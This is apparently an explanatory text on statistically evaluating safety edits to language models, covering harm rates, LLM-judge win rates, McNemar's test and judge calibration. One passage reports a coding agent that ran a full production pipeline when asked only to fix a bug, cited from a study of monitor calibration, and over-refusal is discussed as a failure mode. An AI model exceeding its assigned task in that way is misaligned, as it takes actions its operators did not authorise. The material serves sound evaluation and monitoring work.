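Pairwise verdicts can reverse a ranking even when no absolute score is involved. In *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) trained small add-on modules that rewrite a model's harmful answers. Each module handles one kind of harm, such as violence or social bias, and a router chooses among them. Two judges, Llama 70B and Mistral Small 24B, compared each rewritten answer with the harmful original, using criteria specific to that kind of harm.

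For most kinds of harm, the win rates were close to 100 per cent whichever model was the judge. For sexual content, however, the module built on IBM's Granite 3.3 2B had a win rate on BeaverTails answers of 88 per cent with Llama as the judge and 56 per cent with Mistral. Averaging over all six kinds of harm would have hidden most of that gap.

Campbell and colleagues tried three ways of combining the modules with the router when training the system, and which one was best also depended on the judge. The table gives the 2B system's win rates for sexual content in SafeRLHF, another set of harmful answers.

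| How the system was trained | Llama 70B | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|
| Modules first, then the router alone | 76% | 79% |
| Modules first, then modules and router together | 55% | 72% |
| Modules and router together from the start | 86% | 48% |

Joint training from the start ranked first with Llama as the judge and last with Mistral. The win rates behind these rankings are consistent with a sample of only 29 answers, so chance may have contributed to the disagreement, but the 8B system shows a similar split. With Llama as the judge, the 8B system's win rate was 83 per cent with joint training from the start and 69 per cent when modules were trained first and then jointly. With Mistral, the rates were 48 and 79 per cent.

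The high win rates elsewhere reflect the weak-baseline problem, because the judges always compared the corrections with the original harmful answer. On SafeRLHF, the trained 2B module for violence had win rates of 100 and 99 per cent from the two judges. The ordinary Granite 2B model, which the researchers only prompted to correct the answer, had the same rates. The training may have had no benefit, or it may have produced better corrections that this comparison couldn't detect.

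Scoring the corrections with a classifier could help explain why Llama and Mistral disagree about sexual content. Campbell and colleagues used Granite Guardian, IBM's safety classifier, to sort the original answers by type of harm, but did not report scoring the corrections with it. If it still flagged many corrections, Llama's high win rates would include answers that were only partly repaired. If it flagged almost none, Mistral would be picking the originals for some reason other than the harm the classifier detects, such as their relevance to the request.

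## Using both metrics in one evaluation

A harm rate and a win rate are easiest to interpret together when they come from the same models and prompts. Suppose a developer has an original model and two edited versions, A and B, and wants to release one of the edited versions. The developer could reasonably test all three models on 300 prompts that invite harmful answers and 500 harmless prompts. A safety classifier labels every answer, and an LLM judge compares the models in pairs.

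### Setting up the comparison

All three models answer the same prompts with the same settings. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If A and B answered different samples, one could score better just because its questions were easier. With shared prompts, a hard question is hard for both edits, so much of that variation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

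The harmful and harmless prompts need separate results, because a refusal is usually right on one set and wrong on the other. In *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), safety training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts from 2.8 to 16.0 per cent. A harm rate over all the prompts would not have revealed the extra refusals. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, used a third group for "dual-use" prompts, which fit neither set. One example is a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance, where a general answer is safe but a detailed one might not be.

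The developer should choose the classifier's threshold, the judge's instructions and the rule for picking a winner before seeing any results. Otherwise they could easily settle on whichever choices favour the edit they prefer. A threshold set for one judge also can't be reused for another. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) describes a coding agent that ran a full production pipeline when its task was only to fix a bug and write tests. On a severity scale from 1 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave this a 2 and GPT-5.5 gave it a 7, so a threshold of 5 would flag it with GPT-5.5 as the judge but not with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

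The next step is a coherence check, because a classifier may label nonsense as harmless. The judge prompt in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) has separate labels for clear refusals and for computer code unrelated to the question. The judge gives an alignment score from 0 to 100 only when neither label applies. A similar label for broken text would catch an edit that has damaged the model. Broken answers should stay in the results as failures, because dropping them would leave each model with a different set of prompts.

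People then label answers from every model without knowing which model wrote them. The three models give 900 answers to the harmful prompts, so labelling them all takes 15 hours at a minute each. The main harm rates then don't depend on the classifier. If that takes too long, the developer can draw prompts at random and have people label all three models' answers to each one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends this design, with at least 30 labelled answers per model. It also requires tuning the judge's prompt on other data, because a judge tuned on the labelled answers will look more accurate than it is on the rest. Thirty labels are too few to measure recall when harm is rare. At a harm rate of 2 per cent, there is a 55 per cent chance that 30 random answers include no harmful ones.

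An evaluation needs labels on the edited model's answers as well as the original model's. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, calibrated a cheap judge's scores on one model's answers and applied the calibration to four other systems. GPT-5 supplied the reference scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. The calibration worked for three of the systems but overstated the quality of the fourth, which was deliberately unhelpful, by 0.31. An edit that changes how a model refuses could cause a similar failure, which would go undetected without labels on the edited model's answers.

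Finally, the judge compares A with the original, B with the original, and A with B, with each pair presented in both orders. Comparing A with B directly matters because both edits might beat a weak original almost every time. The evaluation should report wins, ties and losses separately so that readers can recalculate the win rate under another rule for ties. It should also report the share of verdicts that changed with the order. Each model's typical answer length and refusal rate help readers see whether the judge might have been responding to length.

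### Sample sizes and margins of error

If edit B gives no harmful answers to the 300 harmful prompts, its true harm rate could still be about 1 per cent. A model with a true harm rate of h gives no harmful answers to 300 independent prompts with probability (1 − h)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when h is 0.99 per cent, so any higher rate would make the result quite surprising. A good approximation for any number of prompts n is:

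95 per cent upper limit after no harmful answers = 3 / n

If a labeller finds no harmful answers in 300, the upper limit on the true rate is 1.0 per cent. One harmful answer would raise that limit to 1.6 per cent. Both limits assume perfect labels. If the labeller catches only 65 per cent of harmful answers and finds none in 300, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5 per cent.

For a win rate p without ties, the 95 per cent margin of error is:

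margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of 4.4 points, so a measured win rate of 53 per cent is compatible with no preference. The developer would need about 780 prompts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true win rate of 55 per cent.

Ties counted as half a win reduce the margin of error, because a tie's score is closer to the average than a win's or a loss's. If 40 per cent of the 500 comparisons are ties, the margin for a win rate near 50 per cent is 3.4 percentage points. Judging each pair in both orders gives 1,000 verdicts but still only 500 prompts, so using 1,000 in the formula would make the result look more precise than it is.

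Repeated answers to one prompt cause the same problem. Yuan and colleagues generated four answers to each of about 9,000 prompts. If the scores of answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, four answers give only as much information as 1.6 independent ones. One solution is to resample whole prompts, as Landesberg did with 5,000 prompts. In Arawjo's simulations, however, most intervals based on resampling were too narrow when there were fewer than 100 prompts.

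### McNemar's test for paired harm labels

Separate margins for A and B ignore the fact that both edits answered the same prompts. McNemar's test uses this pairing. Suppose people label both edits' answers to the 300 harmful prompts and get these counts:

| | B harmless | B harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless | 277 | 4 | 281 |
| A harmful | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| Total | 291 | 9 | 300 |

A's harm rate is 6.3 per cent and B's is 3.0 per cent. The two edits have the same label on 282 prompts, so those prompts give no evidence about which is safer. Of the other 18, A alone was harmful on 14 and B alone on 4. If the edits were equally safe, each of these 18 prompts would be as likely to count against A as against B, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4, in either direction, would be 3.1 per cent.

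This exact version of the test is too cautious, because with so few prompts the probability can take only certain values. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of getting exactly the observed count:

mid-p = 2 × P(X ≤ 4) − P(X = 4)

Here X is the number of heads in 18 fair coin tosses, and the result is 1.9 per cent. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) checked both versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal level of 5 per cent, the mid-p version's false positive rate never exceeded 5 per cent. The exact version's rate never exceeded 3.7 per cent, so it is more likely to miss real differences. On data from 161 cancer patients, the exact version gave a p-value of 5.3 per cent and the mid-p version 3.5 per cent, on either side of the usual threshold.

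Ignoring the pairing would also have changed the conclusion about the edits. A standard test for two independent groups of 300 gives a p-value of 0.053, which many researchers would report as no significant difference.

The test doesn't measure the size of the difference, so the developer should also report an interval. Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price method for small paired samples, which adds one to each of the two disagreeing counts and two to the total before calculating the interval. In this example, A's harm rate is between 0.4 and 6.2 points higher than B's, so B is probably safer, but its advantage could be tiny.

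Very safe models may disagree too rarely for the test to detect a difference. Even if every disagreement favours the same edit, the mid-p value falls below 5 per cent only when there are at least five. Comparing all three models with one another gives three chances of a false positive, so the developer should either name the main comparison in advance or use a stricter threshold.

With classifier labels instead of human ones, the test shows only whether the classifier flags the edits at different rates. This problem remains even when the classifier and people agree closely. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a biased judge's labels agreed with human ones at a kappa of 0.81, usually considered excellent, yet about 37 per cent of tests on the judge's labels found a difference that did not exist.

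### Calibrating a cheap judge's win rate

People can rarely compare every pair, but researchers can use a small sample of human verdicts to correct the judge's. Sood describes a method in which the judge gives a signal z for every pair, such as its verdict or the difference between the scores it gives the two responses separately. People judge a random sample of the pairs, and the researcher uses their verdicts to estimate m(z), A's win rate among people when the judge's signal is z. The calibrated win rate is the average of m(z) over the remaining pairs.

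Suppose the judge compares A with B on 1,000 harmless prompts and people judge 200 of the pairs.

| Judge's verdict | Share of pairs | A's win rate among people | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 60% | 60% | 36 points |
| Tie | 10% | 50% | 5 points |
| B is better | 30% | 25% | 7.5 points |

The judge gives A a win rate of 65 per cent, which calibration lowers to 48.5 per cent. The judge was right less often when it chose A (60 per cent) than when it chose B (75 per cent), as one would expect if it were biased toward A's style.

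The shape chosen for m(z) can undo this correction. Sood suggests a symmetric logistic curve as a natural choice, but that curve assumes the judge is equally reliable whichever model it picks. Fitted to this example, it would give a calibrated win rate of 54.5 per cent and still favour A. Interventions often change style, so a separate average for each verdict is safer.

The method also assumes that the labelled pairs are a random sample of the pairs under test and that the human verdicts are the right standard. The researcher should estimate m(z) on different pairs from those used for the final average. The margin of error must include the uncertainty in m(z), which is often the largest part. Sood proposes measuring this uncertainty by refitting the curve several times, each time leaving out part of the labelled sample. Sood proves that the estimate approaches the true win rate as the sample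 grows, but the paper's data analysis covers how well a judge orders answers, not the accuracy of the calibrated win rates.

A weak judge adds little to the human labels. Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels the combined data are worth:

effective labels = L / (1 − ρ² × (1 − L/N))

L is the number of labelled pairs, N is the total number of pairs, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In the example, ρ² is about 0.10, so 200 labels are worth about 217. If ρ² were 0.4, the lowest level Arawjo considers worthwhile, they would be worth 294.

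Results on real preferences are similarly modest. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) estimated models' win rates among people from 100 human labels. Adding a calibrated judge reduced the typical error from 3.8 percentage points to 3.7. Chen and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using 414 to 494 human votes per pair, and treated only a tenth of the votes as known. Their best methods gave 90 per cent intervals 27 to 30 points wide. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 known votes alone would have given intervals of about 23 to 26 points, so the judges did not make the estimates more precise. The calibration was still useful as a check, because in some cases intervals based only on the judge's verdicts never contained the true win rate.

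The Rogan–Gladen correction adjusts a harm rate for classifier error using the classifier's recall and false-positive rate, which are probabilities given the true label. Calibrating a win rate instead uses the probability that people agree with the judge, given its verdict. That probability changes with how often each model really wins.

For example, suppose a judge picks the better answer 80 per cent of the time, whatever it compares. If A and B are equally good, people agree with 80 per cent of its verdicts for each. Now suppose a new edit is better than B on 80 per cent of prompts. The judge picks the new edit 68 per cent of the time, and reusing the agreement rates from A and B gives a win rate of 61 per cent. The Rogan–Gladen formula, applied to the same verdicts, gives the correct 80 per cent.

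That correction has a wide margin of error, with intervals 76 to 96 points wide in Chen and colleagues' test. Collecting new labels for each pair of models removes the main reason to accept such intervals for a win rate.

Lee and colleagues show how to allocate a limited number of labels when estimating a corrected rate. After a pilot with about ten answers of each true label, they put more labels where errors contribute most to the uncertainty. For a safety classifier and a model that is rarely harmful, almost all of the labels should go to harmless answers, because false alarms make up most of the measured rate.

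### Limits, weighted sums and separate results

A developer who has both metrics still needs a rule for choosing between A and B. Suppose A's win rate against the original on the harmless prompts is 60 per cent and B's is 52 per cent, while their harm rates are 6.3 and 3.0 per cent, as before.

One rule sets a limit on the harm rate and uses the win rate only to choose among models that meet it. The limit should apply to the upper end of the harm rate's confidence interval. If the limit is 5 per cent, B narrowly fails despite its measured rate of 3 per cent, because 9 harmful answers out of 300 are compatible with a true rate of just over 5 per cent. The developer would have to test B on more prompts or release neither edit.

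Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, built a similar rule into training. Their method trains a model to be as helpful as possible under a deliberately pessimistic limit on harm, then tests it on prompts kept out of training. If the upper confidence bound on harm exceeds the limit, the method returns "no solution found" instead of a model. The limit applies to the average score from a cost model, which they trained only on comparisons between answers. Such scores have no natural zero, so a limit of zero doesn't correspond to any particular harm rate. The guarantee covers chance variation in the test but not errors in the cost model's scores.

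A strict limit rejects many acceptable models if the test is small. With 300 prompts, a model must give no harmful answers to show with 95 per cent confidence that its harm rate is below 1 per cent. A model with a true rate of 0.5 per cent would pass only 22 per cent of the time. With 1,000 prompts, it could give up to four harmful answers and would pass 44 per cent of the time.

A weighted sum always produces a ranking. If the score is the win rate minus k times the harm rate, A beats B when k is below 2.4 and loses when k is above it. The choice of k is hard to justify because the value of a point of win rate depends on the prompts and the opponent. A weighted sum makes sense when the developer can estimate the damage from a harmful answer and the benefit of a better one in the same units.

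Researchers can also combine safety and helpfulness within each answer. In training, Yuan and colleagues multiplied a safety score by a helpfulness score, each from 0 to 1, so a clearly unsafe answer to a dangerous request scores zero even if it is very helpful. An evaluation that uses this product has to multiply the two scores for each answer before averaging. Suppose a model gives safe but useless answers half the time and helpful but dangerous ones the other half. Every answer scores zero, but the model's average safety and average helpfulness are both 0.5, and multiplying those averages gives 0.25. The product also gives the same score of zero to a useless refusal and to instructions for a serious attack.

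A judge's prompt can contain a similar rule. *OffsetBias* (2024) tells its judge to consider harmlessness before helpfulness and to pick one answer without declaring a tie. The rule is sensible for a single pair, but over many prompts a model can still offset a few harmful answers with many slightly more helpful ones.

Separate results avoid these problems but leave the choice to the reader. Yuan and colleagues compared a model trained to give the most helpful safe answer with a similar model trained to refuse. Human raters judged 90 per cent of the first model's answers safe, against 87 per cent of the second's. They found the first model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent, and they also preferred its balance between helpfulness and safety. Separate results are enough here because the first model did better on every measure. When the measures conflict,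 the easiest rule to defend is usually to set a limit on harm and then compare the models that meet it by their win rates on harmless prompts, since no number of better answers can then compensate for breaking the limit. Publishing the separate results as well lets readers apply a different limit.

### Win rates on safe answers only

A harmful answer can win a comparison by being more helpful. Calculating win rates only on answers labelled safe is meant to avoid this, but it means each edit is judged on different prompts. For example, if half of the 300 harmful prompts are easy to answer safely and half are hard, an edit that produces safe answers only on the easy half is judged only on that half.

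| | 150 easy prompts | 150 hard prompts | Win rate on safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | Safe, wins 75% | Safe, wins 40% | 57.5% |
| Edit B | Safe, wins 70% | All harmful | 70% |

Edit A is safer than edit B and does better against the original on every kind of prompt that both answer safely. B still has the higher win rate because it answers the hard prompts harmfully, so those prompts are left out of its average.

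Yuan and colleagues' automatic evaluation could have this problem because they averaged helpfulness only over safe answers. Their largest gain, more than one point on a four-point scale, was on malicious prompts, where the two matched models were about equally safe. Selection probably explains little of a gain that large. It could matter more for the small gain on dual-use prompts, where the new model was also safer, so its average included answers to prompts for which the other model's answers were excluded. The human comparisons avoid the problem because people compared helpfulness on every prompt, whether or not the answers were safe.

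The remedy is to use only prompts that both edits answered safely. In the example, A then leads by 75 per cent to 70. But this restriction halves the number of prompts and widens the margin of error near 50 per cent from 5.7 to 8.0 points. The result also applies only to the easy prompts, and adding a third edit could shrink the shared set again and change the win rates already reported.

Alternatively, the developer can keep all 300 prompts and count a harmful answer as a loss. A's win rate stays at 57.5 per cent and B's falls to 35 per cent. This compares the edits on the same prompts, but the win rate no longer measures helpfulness alone, so adding it to a harm rate in a weighted sum would count the same harm twice.

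### What to inspect in each outcome

Both metrics can improve, both can worsen, or they can move in opposite directions. Before interpreting any of these outcomes, the developer should check that each change is larger than its margin of error.

If the harm rate falls and the win rate is above 50 per cent, the main risk is that one change in the wording of the answers produced both results. More apologies could raise the win rate and also lead the classifier to score harmful answers as safer. Human labels on the answers whose classification changed from harmful to harmless would show whether the harm had gone. The developer should also look at the harmless prompts separately. If all the wins come from the harmful prompts, the edit may have made the model safer without making it more useful.

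When both metrics worsen, the coherence labels are the first thing to check. If a steering vector has damaged the text, reducing its strength may fix the problem. If the text is fluent, the problem may be in the training data, such as reversed preference labels. A mistake in the evaluation, such as swapping the two models' names, would also make a successful edit appear to fail on both metrics.

When the harm rate falls but the win rate drops below 50 per cent, over-refusal is the most common explanation to test. The developer can sort the lost comparisons into refusals, broken answers and ordinary answers. If most are refusals of harmless prompts, the edit has made the model less useful. If most are refusals of harmful prompts, the judge may have rewarded compliance, and the losses are no reason to reject the edit. Ordinary answers may have lost because they were shorter. Arawjo simulated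 a judge that rewarded length and used it to compare 60 pairs of answers. The plainer, shorter versions were better by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge scored them 0.08 points lower. A correction based on 15 human-labelled items per version put them 1.43 points ahead.

A higher harm rate with a win rate above 50 per cent may mean that the model has become more willing to answer everything. People should read the newly flagged answers, starting with the most severe. If the answers are harmful, the edit fails the harm limit, whatever its win rate. If they are mostly false alarms, such as refusals that name the danger or harmless answers that mention a minority group, the true harm rate may not have risen. People should also check whether a more confident tone or more formatting could have produced the wins. If the harm is real but confined to one category, the developer may be able to fix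 the model's answers in that category and rerun the whole test with new prompts, so that the fix isn't fitted to the old ones.
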